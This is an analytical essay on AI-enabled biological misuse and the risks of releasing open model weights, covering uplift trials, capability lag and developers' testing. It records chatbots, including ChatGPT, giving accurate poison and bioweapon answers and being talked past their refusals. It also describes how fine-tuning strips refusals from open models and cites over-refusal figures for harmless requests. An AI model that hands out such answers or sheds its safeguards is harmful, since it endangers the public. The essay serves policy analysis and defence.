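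If AI multiplies everyone's chance of success by the same factor, it produces far more extra successes per attempt among people who were already nearly capable. Suppose a task has five steps that must all succeed. A novice has a 10% chance at each, and a trained biologist has a 90% chance at four of them and a 10% chance at the fifth. These numbers are invented. The novice succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and the biologist about once in 15. If AI raises the chance at the fifth step to 50% for both, each becomes five times as likely to succeed. The novice now succeeds once in 20,000 attempts and the biologist about once in three.

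No wet-lab trial with trained participants seems to be public, and this is the most important gap in the research. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, September 2026) describes a report on ordinary scientific work by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. If this is also true of dangerous work, the gains Anthropic measured on paper would be smaller in the laboratory for experts as well as novices. But a scientist doing familiar experiments needs less help than one trying something outside their speciality.

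Righetti, who worked on the 2025 trial, wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now, but expects these to be much harder to run than the novice trial. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, Righetti writes that experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer supervision because it could be misused.

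### Volunteers and attackers

Unlike a real attacker, the volunteers in Boston worked openly in a fully equipped laboratory, with the materials in stock and staff who tested their samples. An attacker would have to obtain all this without arousing suspicion, combine the separate steps and then use the result. The trial didn't test whether AI helps with any of that. Participants in Amazon's study wrote plans that did cover obtaining materials and avoiding detection, and AI did not meaningfully improve the biology plans.

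In other ways, the volunteers were worse off than an attacker would be. They had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, could not study the subject at home, and could not ask anyone for help, even in an online forum. They were also paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, which is a weaker motive than an attacker's.

These differences certainly affect how many people succeed, but their effect on uplift is less obvious. The time allowed is one example. By the end of the trial, people with AI had got further through most of the steps but had not finished more often. With another two months, it seems plausible to me either that they would have done so or that the people without AI would have caught up.

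The internet group couldn't ask another person for advice, much like a loner who is afraid of discovery, so the trial makes a fair comparison for that kind of attacker. AI would add less for a less cautious attacker, who could ask an acquaintance or post an innocent-sounding question online. For a group that can recruit a trained biologist, the relevant evidence would come from trials with experts rather than novices, and those trials are missing.

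Of the 153 volunteers, 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions, even though Active Site was paying them. A determined attacker might persist for longer. But if Righetti's earlier estimates are right and most would-be attackers give up within a few months, helping people start quickly could matter more than we would expect from the completion rates, because it might keep some of them going.

Parry and colleagues asked respondents how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the trial's results. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would be 0.7%. So the respondents thought that a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly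 double the risk, presumably because many outbreaks would not involve novices and most novices would never try. These estimates are opinions, but they give reason to doubt that uplift in a trial translates directly into deaths.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to calculate how much AI help would be too much, using a formula much like N × p × D. They could produce rough figures for cyberattacks, but judged the evidence on biology too thin to support a number.

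More trials would help, and Righetti proposes running one about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some leading biology tests for models. But a team of four spent more than a year on it, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Righetti also points out that waiting for the next trial makes sense only if a company can still strengthen its safeguards afterwards, which it can't do once it has released a model openly.

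## What can a closed service stop that an open model cannot?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the safeguards available to a closed service. How much this matters depends on how well closed services apply those safeguards and how soon open models gain the abilities that closed services restrict.

### What survives a download

| Safeguard | On a closed service | Once people have the weights |
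|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work unless a user talks the model round | Work unless a user alters the model |
| Filters on questions and answers | The company can check every exchange | Only a host that chooses to run filters has them |
| Account monitoring | The company can look at a whole series of questions | Nobody sees what people ask on their own machines |
| Bans | The company can close the account | There is no account to close |
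| Reports to the police | The company may know who asked | The developer has nothing to report |
| Repair after a fault | A new version replaces the old one for everyone | Old copies keep working |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Works | Works unless a user trains the material back in |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, makes much the same distinction. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on controlling access to the model, and that people who have the weights can often easily reverse trained refusals.

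A company that hosts an open model can choose to filter requests and watch accounts, but a user it turns away can use the model elsewhere.

Monitoring and bans also make refusals more effective, because they limit how often someone can try. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous question nine times in ten, and an attacker needs answers to five such questions. On a private machine, the attacker can keep asking and will eventually get all five. Now suppose that on a closed service every refusal carries a 20% chance of a permanent ban. On each try, the attacker has a 10% chance of an answer and an 18% chance of a ban (0.9 × 0.2). The chance of getting an answer before a ban is therefore

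0.10 / (0.10 + 0.18) ≈ 36%

and the chance of getting all five is about 0.6%, although the model itself is exactly the same. I made these figures up, and an attacker who can easily open new accounts would do much better.

The safeguard most likely to survive open release is removing dangerous material from the training data. If a model never learned something, removing its refusals won't reveal it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests of how well AI agents handle biological tasks, lists this safeguard among the measures that suit both open and closed models. But developers don't always take this step. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection AI removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the training data of its open model, but left filters aimed at particular harms for future models.

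A closed service can also give different people different answers. *ABC-Bench* discusses a proposal to keep the most dangerous biological abilities out of widely available models while giving access to accredited researchers who pass an identity check. The developer of an open model can't vary access this way, so it must either risk helping a stranger with bad intentions or refuse a vaccine researcher. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones, which presumably resembled the harmful ones. A malicious user can alter the model to avoid the refusals, while an ordinary researcher may just put up with them.

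### The people who asked ChatGPT about poisons

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. The requests surged after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in summer 2025, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026).

ChatGPT answered some users' questions about bioweapons and poisons. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some "deadly accurate", according to Pearl (2026) in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. The instructions were reportedly simple enough for a high school student to follow. OpenAI said that most of the requests concerned poisons, that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and that it can detect and disrupt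 attempts to get dangerous biological information.

OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It says it contacts the police when it sees a credible real-world danger. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that the law did not require the company to report anyone.

The refusals failed, but monitoring caught at least some of the requests. Nobody could have counted those requests if the users had run a model on their own computers. The bans were of limited use because they couldn't take back answers users had already read, and banned users could still download an open model.

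A report to the police is different because it can lead somebody to investigate the person who asked. Reporting users is probably the most valuable thing a closed service can do that the developer of an open model can't, but OpenAI didn't report anyone to the police in any of these cases. That may have been the right decision, because plenty of people ask about poison for a crime novel or after watching a documentary, and giving the police hundreds of harmless names has drawbacks too. The public accounts don't include how many of these users seemed serious.

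A company that runs a closed service can have good safeguards available and choose to set them loosely. According to The Decoder, OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. Staff kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly also told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers.

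Other companies' chatbots have had similar problems. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation. Researchers described chatbots contradicting their own warnings and giving sensitive information to users who applied known tricks, and one expert called the protections a "flimsy wooden fence". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the information was already public and did not enable real harm, which is an appeal to the substitution test. If they are right, the same defence applies to open models that give the same answers.

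### How readily do open models answer?

In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared the open model's answers with those of closed American models. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

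This is a fair comparison of what an ordinary user would get, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai's service might add, while the American models had their developers' filters switched on. The test also scored whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so a model that gave detailed but wrong answers would be rated very dangerous.

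CAISI also tried publicly known tricks for getting around GLM-5.2's refusals, but these often made the model's answers less detailed. CAISI did not test a version of the model with its refusals removed, and it treats its results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model.

For *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 leading models with almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses of AI. It found that about a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Openness alone did not determine how safe a model was. The two safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open. But two open models with their safeguards removed complied with nearly every request.

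The non-profit judged the answers but did not test whether they helped a person do anything, so its figure cannot be compared with the uplift measured in laboratory trials. The results still suggest that a developer can train an open model to refuse about as well as a closed one, but that this training gives little protection against anyone willing to use an altered copy. Tech Against Terrorism opposes banning open models and would rather track and restrict the distribution of altered ones.

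Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) had shown the same weakness three years earlier in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They gave 17 people one to three hours with two versions of Meta's Llama 2, then the largest open-weight model. One was the version Meta had published, and the other had been altered to remove its refusals. The participants pretended to be terrorists seeking the 1918 pandemic influenza virus and were told to make their intentions obvious.

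Participants did not disguise their requests, because Gopal and colleagues wanted to simulate a future model with safeguards good enough to detect even disguised ones. The published version of Llama 2 almost always refused, and the altered version nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained all the information needed, though one came close, and both versions produced made-up facts and references that wasted people's time. Altering the model cost about $200, while training it cost Meta an estimated $5 million.

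Critics objected that the study had no group that used only the internet. Gopal and colleagues themselves wrote that online sources and scientific papers contained enough information to map out several routes. They also filled some of the gaps by asking the model questions that no participant had thought of. One of the researchers replied that the main claim was about future models, which would be much more capable and make fewer mistakes, and that people could easily remove existing safeguards.

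That reply is reasonable, but it means the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. The comparison between the two versions of Llama 2 is good evidence that trained refusals don't survive alteration, even without a comparison group that used only the internet. The claim that future models would let many people obtain dangerous viruses was a forecast. The 2025 laboratory trial, which used far stronger models, did not bear out that forecast, though it may still prove right about later models.

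The paper also assumed that closed models would stay safe as long as their developers could monitor and update them. The ChatGPT requests show that this was too optimistic.

### How far behind are open models?

If open models were always much weaker than closed ones, the loss of safeguards might not matter much. The usual measure of this gap is the *capability lag*, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

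To measure it, researchers give many models the same tests, find an earlier closed model that scored about as well as the open one, and count the months between their releases. When the tests differ in difficulty, CAISI uses a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

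P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance at a task exactly as difficult as it is able. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its spring 2026 evaluation of the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave that model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

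The research group Epoch AI has its own general index of ability, and its *Open-weight models* gives a separate figure for cyber skills. The estimates differ a good deal.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber | Leading releases, January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
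| CAISI | Five fields combined | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The British figures show a shrinking gap in cyber skills, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

The measured lag between open and closed models depends heavily on who chooses the tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro matched closed models that were about two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and kept some of them private, found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. A developer may select tests on which its model does well or train towards public ones, so the eight-month estimate is probably closer to the truth for general ability.

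*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. A week earlier, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had reported that Kimi K3 beat them in one ranking of front-end coding. In the assessment's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

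AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the abilities available to everyone have increased.

Estimates of how many months open models lag behind closed ones can be biased in either direction. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to cross a threshold will often have had a lucky result. Researchers usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to get lucky and may make the lag look longer. But researchers can only time a gap once an open model has closed it, which can make the lag look shorter. If closed models have just made a leap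 that open models will need two years to match, the average won't include it yet.

### Is the lag shorter in biology?

Most of these measurements concern hacking, coding or general ability, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other areas. Open models may be closer to closed ones in science. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 79% on difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 44% and 78% on a private programming test. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did slightly better on the science test than Claude Opus 4.6, which was only about two months older.

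The most specific public comparison comes from a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology that OpenAI ran before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

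On that test, closed models had hardly any lead over open ones. But a written test can miss differences that matter in practice, particularly if the leading models all score near the top of what it can measure. The result is also more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months open models lag in biology. If the gap is still that small, the lag of about four months in general ability overstates how long dangerous biological help is available only through closed services.

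### What are a few months worth?

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. In cybersecurity, for example, a software company with access to the best closed model can use it to find and repair flaws in its own products before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards.

Biological defences generally take longer. Gopal and colleagues point out that variants of the Covid-19 virus spread around the world in weeks, while developing and distributing countermeasures took over a year. A few months might be enough to tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening, which *ABC-Bench* lists among the possible defences, works regardless of the model a customer has used. But a few months is not enough to build a large stock of protective equipment or a good system for detecting new diseases.

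The lag between closed and open models reduces risk only slightly unless defenders use the time. Suppose that once an open model reaches some level of ability, it adds a fixed amount of risk every year. Over the ten years after a closed model first reaches that level, an eight-month lag removes eight months of this added risk, or just under 7% of the total. If defenders use those eight months to build something that halves the added risk from then on, the total falls by about 53%.

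The lag also protects people only to the extent that closed services keep their most dangerous abilities from attackers. If a closed chatbot already gives an attacker what they need, an open model that offers the same help eight months later adds privacy and unlimited attempts, but little new knowledge. Closed models can themselves shorten the lag. Pearl describes how developers can secretly train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, and then publish the weights.

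An open model can catch up with a closed one quickly, leaving little time to prepare. OpenAI at first thought GPT-5 might help people with little education create biological hazards. By the spring of 2026, CAISI had found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone could download, was about as capable as GPT-5 overall. OpenAI had lowered its risk rating of GPT-5 by then, and equal general ability doesn't guarantee equal ability in biology. But if the original rating was right and the two models are equally good at biology, the world had about eight months to prepare for an open model that OpenAI would have considered high-risk.

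## Do developers test for misuse before they release weights?

OpenAI could give GPT-5 a risk rating, whether or not the rating was correct, because it had tested for the danger. A developer that could run such tests but chooses not to is showing *willful ignorance*.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Nobody can recall open weights, so a test after release can only help people judge how worried they should be. Testing before release therefore matters more to the public for open-weight models than for closed ones.

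It may be worth less than nothing to the developer. If a test goes badly, the company has to shelve a model it has already paid for, or publish it and risk being remembered as the company that knew. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model would do $10 billion of harm. Publishing would earn the company $100 million. A test costs $2 million and always gives the right answer, and the company would hold back a model that failed. (I made these figures up, though the test costs about as much as the 2025 laboratory trial did. They leave out the good the model would do for its users.)

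| Choice | Expected gain to the developer, if it pays for none of the harm | Expected gain to everyone, including the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish without testing | $100 million | −$400 million |
| Test, then publish only if safe | $93 million | $93 million |
| Publish nothing | $0 | $0 |

Testing leaves society as a whole $493 million better off than releasing the weights untested, but leaves the developer $7 million worse off. The developer would prefer to test only if it expected to pay for more than 1.4% of the harm, perhaps through lawsuits or lost business. This is consistent with what Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models.

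The example assumes that a bad result would stop the release. If the company would publish the weights anyway, a test reduces the risk only by warning others, such as people who screen orders for synthetic DNA.

A developer can also test for misuse and get an unclear answer. In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all released models with extra biological safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of notes on a large international report.

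Other developers can't afford good evidence. A small start-up is unlikely to pay for a laboratory trial like the one in 2025 or a written trial as large as Amazon's, but this excuses it only from the expensive tests. Reflection AI, itself a start-up, ran Beam and twelve other open models through seven automated biology tests, three times each. A company that can train a frontier model and publish pages of coding results can afford to do the same.

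Outsiders can't easily tell why a developer has said nothing about misuse testing. It may not know how its model could be misused, or it may have tested the model and kept the results secret. Suspicion seems fair when a company carefully measures what its customers will like but skips a cheap test that might produce a result they dislike.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates reveal little about a model that users can alter. So OpenAI trained a copy until it almost never refused, and trained it further to be as good at biology as the company could make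 it. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

OpenAI then compared the altered copy with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered copy beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit, ran four more tests and found the two models about equal on average. The altered copy scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to open models' biological abilities but would not significantly advance them, and this contributed to its decision to publish.

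I think this is the right kind of test. OpenAI compared the worst case for gpt-oss with rival open models that it had given no extra training, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. Wallace and colleagues also admit that their training data was limited and that someone else might get more capability out of the model.

However, this conclusion depends on o3 being a safe model to compare against. The notes on the international report say that o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. OpenAI itself judged this to be below "High". When it released gpt-oss, which stayed below that threshold, it had just begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product, as "High". The study also had no participants using the model, so it measured what the model could answer, not how much it helped anyone.

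The study also reports that OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biological sources. OpenAI expected the model to do worse at biology than a similar closed model trained without the halving, but the two did about equally well. Casper and colleagues cite other experiments in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, so filtering may work only when developers apply it more thoroughly.

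### Reflection's twenty volunteers

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial in which Reflection recruited twenty participants with no scientific background and at most an undergraduate education. Each had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous biological task, with only an AI model to help. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3, and nobody knew which model they had. An expert then scored the plans against a list of 14 elements.

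| Model | People | Scored zero | Highest score | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 10 | 9 | About 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 8 | 56 | 0 | 6.6 |

One person scored about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points. Without that person, the group's mean falls to about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges the outlier and the small numbers, says the difference is not statistically significant, and concludes only that neither model gives novices material help.

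The trial can't support even that. It had no group without AI, so it compares two models with each other and can't measure how much either one adds to what people could do with the internet alone. AI didn't raise the scores of the 17 people who got zero, since nobody can score lower. The person who scored 56 is harder to dismiss, because when a weapon might kill very many people, the rare capable novice matters much more than the median one. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If one novice in ten could do equally well with Beam, a group of ten would still contain no such person about 35% of the time.

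Beam's lower score may also be due more to refusals than to a lack of knowledge. On a written test about human pathogens, it got the highest score of the 13 open models Reflection compared. Beam refused 65% of the 398 high-risk biological requests Reflection tried, while ten of the other twelve models refused 36% or fewer. An attacker could alter Beam to stop it refusing, and Reflection's account of its biological tests includes no test of an altered copy like the one OpenAI ran.

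The trial covered only one task and did not test practical work, because the volunteers had no laboratory. Reflection treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several and says it has begun work on wet-lab trials for more capable models.

### When every step looks small

Both companies judged their models largely by marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that this is how to assess openness. Reflection includes marginal risk in its rating system. It rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning the model does not materially help attackers over defenders or expand the threat relative to comparable open models.

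The difficulty, as in the knitting example, is that each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. In 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. About fourteen months later, Reflection compared Beam with twelve open models, including gpt-oss. Both companies found little added risk, and both may have been right. But by then, a model could be no worse than the other open models and still outscore most experts on the pathogen test. Beam and the twelve others all scored between 48% and 61%, and 31% is already better than the typical expert.

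If a rule allowed any release that raised the total risk by up to 10%, 24 releases at the limit would multiply the risk by almost ten (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8) without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warned in their study that a series of open releases could reach high or even critical levels of ability without any single one being a clear jump, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the increase from each release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that small increases can add up to a substantial one.

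A fixed ceiling, such as OpenAI's "High" level, would solve this problem in principle, although a company can move its own ceiling or reinterpret a result that comes close to it. Reflection's "Limited" rating has no ceiling, because the models it uses for comparison change as the field advances.

Defenders of open release reply that if an attacker can already download Kimi K3, keeping a weaker model like Beam private protects nobody and deprives ordinary users of a cheaper model. This is hard to fault for a weaker model, but some company always has the strongest one, and the argument doesn't apply to it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) therefore reserves the most intensive testing for open releases that would exceed the best closed models.

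A model can also be weaker overall but stronger at some tasks. Beam ranked eighth of the 13 models in general molecular biology but first on the pathogen test. An attacker can use several models and take the best answer from each. Models also differ in how easy they are to run and alter, and in how often they invent facts. OpenAI acknowledged that its comparison of test scores left out these differences.

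The reply works less well for a group of companies than for one. Five developers with equally strong models could each justify publishing by pointing to the other four, even if all five would prefer that none of them published. A developer that waits can still publish later. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, an American developer of open models, proposes widening access to the company's own models in stages as the evidence allows. It notes that a model held back today may become less risky as the world around it changes.

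### What other developers have published

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing altered weights, and no report mentioned releasing a model in stages. The reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard the researchers looked for.

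Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" doesn't mean a company did nothing. They also looked only for measures especially relevant to open weights, so an ordinary biology test of an unaltered model would not have counted. Still, a developer with reassuring results has good reason to publish them.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found similar gaps. Meta said it had assessed CBRN risks but did not report its methods or results. (It later described automated chemical and biological tests of a smaller research model for coding.) Alibaba published a short safety evaluation of Qwen-2.5 that covered crime, fraud, pornography and privacy.

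Z.ai has since become more open about safety. In August 2026 it announced that it would delay the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Z.ai delayed the weights because of the model's skill at hacking, not biology.

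In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, who call worst-case tests of altered models a necessary step before an open release. They recommend that developers judge a model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it, and that they treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. If Z.ai follows this advice, it will be doing what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But the framework contains only recommendations, with no biological test results for GLM-5.3.

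Two outside institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 after its launch on 16 July 2026 and before its weights were public. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. Testing before release is the right order, but eleven days is a short time, and the institutes concentrated on hacking. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines published the weights of its Inkling model in July but held back those of a smaller version until it had tested them.

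Some of the public evidence about Chinese models and biology comes from outsiders. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 readily answered sensitive questions, and Reflection's comparison covered recent models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Reflection is a competitor, but anyone with the same tests can check its figures because the weights are public. One advantage of openness is that outsiders can soon find out what a model can do even if its developer doesn't tell them, though what they find usually comes too late to affect the release.

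According to Tse and colleagues, European rules require companies that publish models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, try to make them misbehave and report serious incidents. These requirements would apply to Mistral, for example, if its Large 4 counts as such a model.

### Models built for biology

Open models trained on biological data, such as DNA and protein sequences, matter here as well as language models. Scientists use them because they can predict what a sequence does or propose new sequences. Researchers have already used such models to design a substantially altered virus, which infects bacteria and not people.

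*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* cites a survey of 375 of these tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards against misuse. The surveyors judged that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, which is about one in seven of the best performers.

Evo 2 is one of the few biological models whose developers filtered the training data for safety. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that changes to the model could undo the effect of the filtering under some circumstances, and recommends further safeguards. The paper tested only Evo 2 and only some kinds of virus, so the result may not apply to other models or viruses. It would also be a little unfair to criticize a developer that took precautions more than the many that took none.

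A specialised biological model is more useful to trained biologists than to novices, who can do little with it because they wouldn't know what to ask it for or what to do with the answer. But AI agents can now operate some of these models for a user who describes a goal in ordinary language. Tests of a language model on its own, like OpenAI's and most of Reflection's, may therefore underestimate what someone could do by combining it with an open biological model.

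### Warnings that outsiders can't check

Supporters of open release also complain about missing evidence. *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn's review of the evidence against open models, explains that the best of it came from Anthropic but rested on data that nobody outside the company could see.

Anthropic announced in 2023 that experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models for dangerous biological knowledge. It concluded that models without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone. It called the effect "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and feared real danger within two or three years. Anthropic did not define "small" or say whether the experts had spent a similar time looking for the same information online. 1a3orn accepted that such statements were some evidence but thought them a poor basis for banning anything.

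The complaint was fair at the time. Anthropic has since reported the size of its trials and how much better people did with its models, so outsiders can now debate the results. Those results support the warning for written plans, but the 2025 laboratory trial, which used models from the period Anthropic was worried about, gave the warning little support.

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. A full set of questions and correct answers about dangerous biology could help an attacker, and so could a detailed account of where a model is most useful. OpenAI did not publish its altered version of gpt-oss and described only in general terms how it had made it. Reflection's experts left several important elements out of their scoring list in case the list was dangerous.

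Companies also benefit commercially from secrecy. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if governments restricted open ones. But Reflection gains if people believe Beam is safe, and it chose the tests and rated the result. Someone who discounts Anthropic's unpublished warnings should equally discount an open-model developer's statement that it tested for CBRN risks if it doesn't give the results.

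Developers can safely publish many details of a misuse trial, including the number of participants, the time they had, the comparison group and the spread of scores. Reflection published these for its trial and withheld the hazardous details. Readers can therefore see that one volunteer scored most of the points in the Kimi K3 group, and can use Reflection's own figures to reject its conclusion.

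## What have violent groups and individuals done with AI so far?

Terrorists and other attackers have used AI to write manifestos, ask about explosives, plan raids and work out why a weapon failed. Tech Against Terrorism tracks public cases in which people used AI as an assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 it had listed more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths.

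The 70 deaths were linked to AI, but AI didn't necessarily cause them. If a man asks a chatbot when a building opens and then shoots ten people there, all ten deaths count as linked to AI, although he could have found the opening hours anywhere. The published totals also don't separate open-weight models from closed ones.

The evidence a case provides about open release depends on whether the attacker used an open or a closed model, whether the model supplied something the attacker lacked, and whether anyone was harmed as a result. In most public cases, at least one of these is unknown.

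### Lone attackers and small cells

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a rented truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained only public information and included warnings against breaking the law. Given his job, he presumably also knew more about explosives than most people, so there is little sign that AI made a difference.

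DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) covers several later cases. In every case below where the AI tool is publicly known, it was a closed model.

| Case | AI tool | Reported use | Did AI supply something the person lacked? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT | Questions about explosives | Probably not | The attacker died and seven people had minor injuries |
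| Pacific Palisades fire, California, 2025 | ChatGPT | Pictures of burning cities and a legal question | No sign of it | A major wildfire |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | ChatGPT | Help with a manifesto | Not for the attack itself | A 16-year-old stabbed classmates |
| Delhi, November 2025 | ChatGPT | Research on bomb-making | Unknown | A deadly explosion |
| British Columbia, February 2026 | ChatGPT | Alleged planning | Unknown | A mass shooting at a school |
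| Montreal, August 2026 | Not disclosed | Alleged planning | Unknown | Police arrested a teenager |

The Delhi case comes closest to the usual fear that AI will help terrorists build weapons. Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion (McElroy, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, 2026). According to Indian investigators' charge sheet, the main suspect reportedly used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket (Byman and Subrahmanian, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, CSIS, July 2026).

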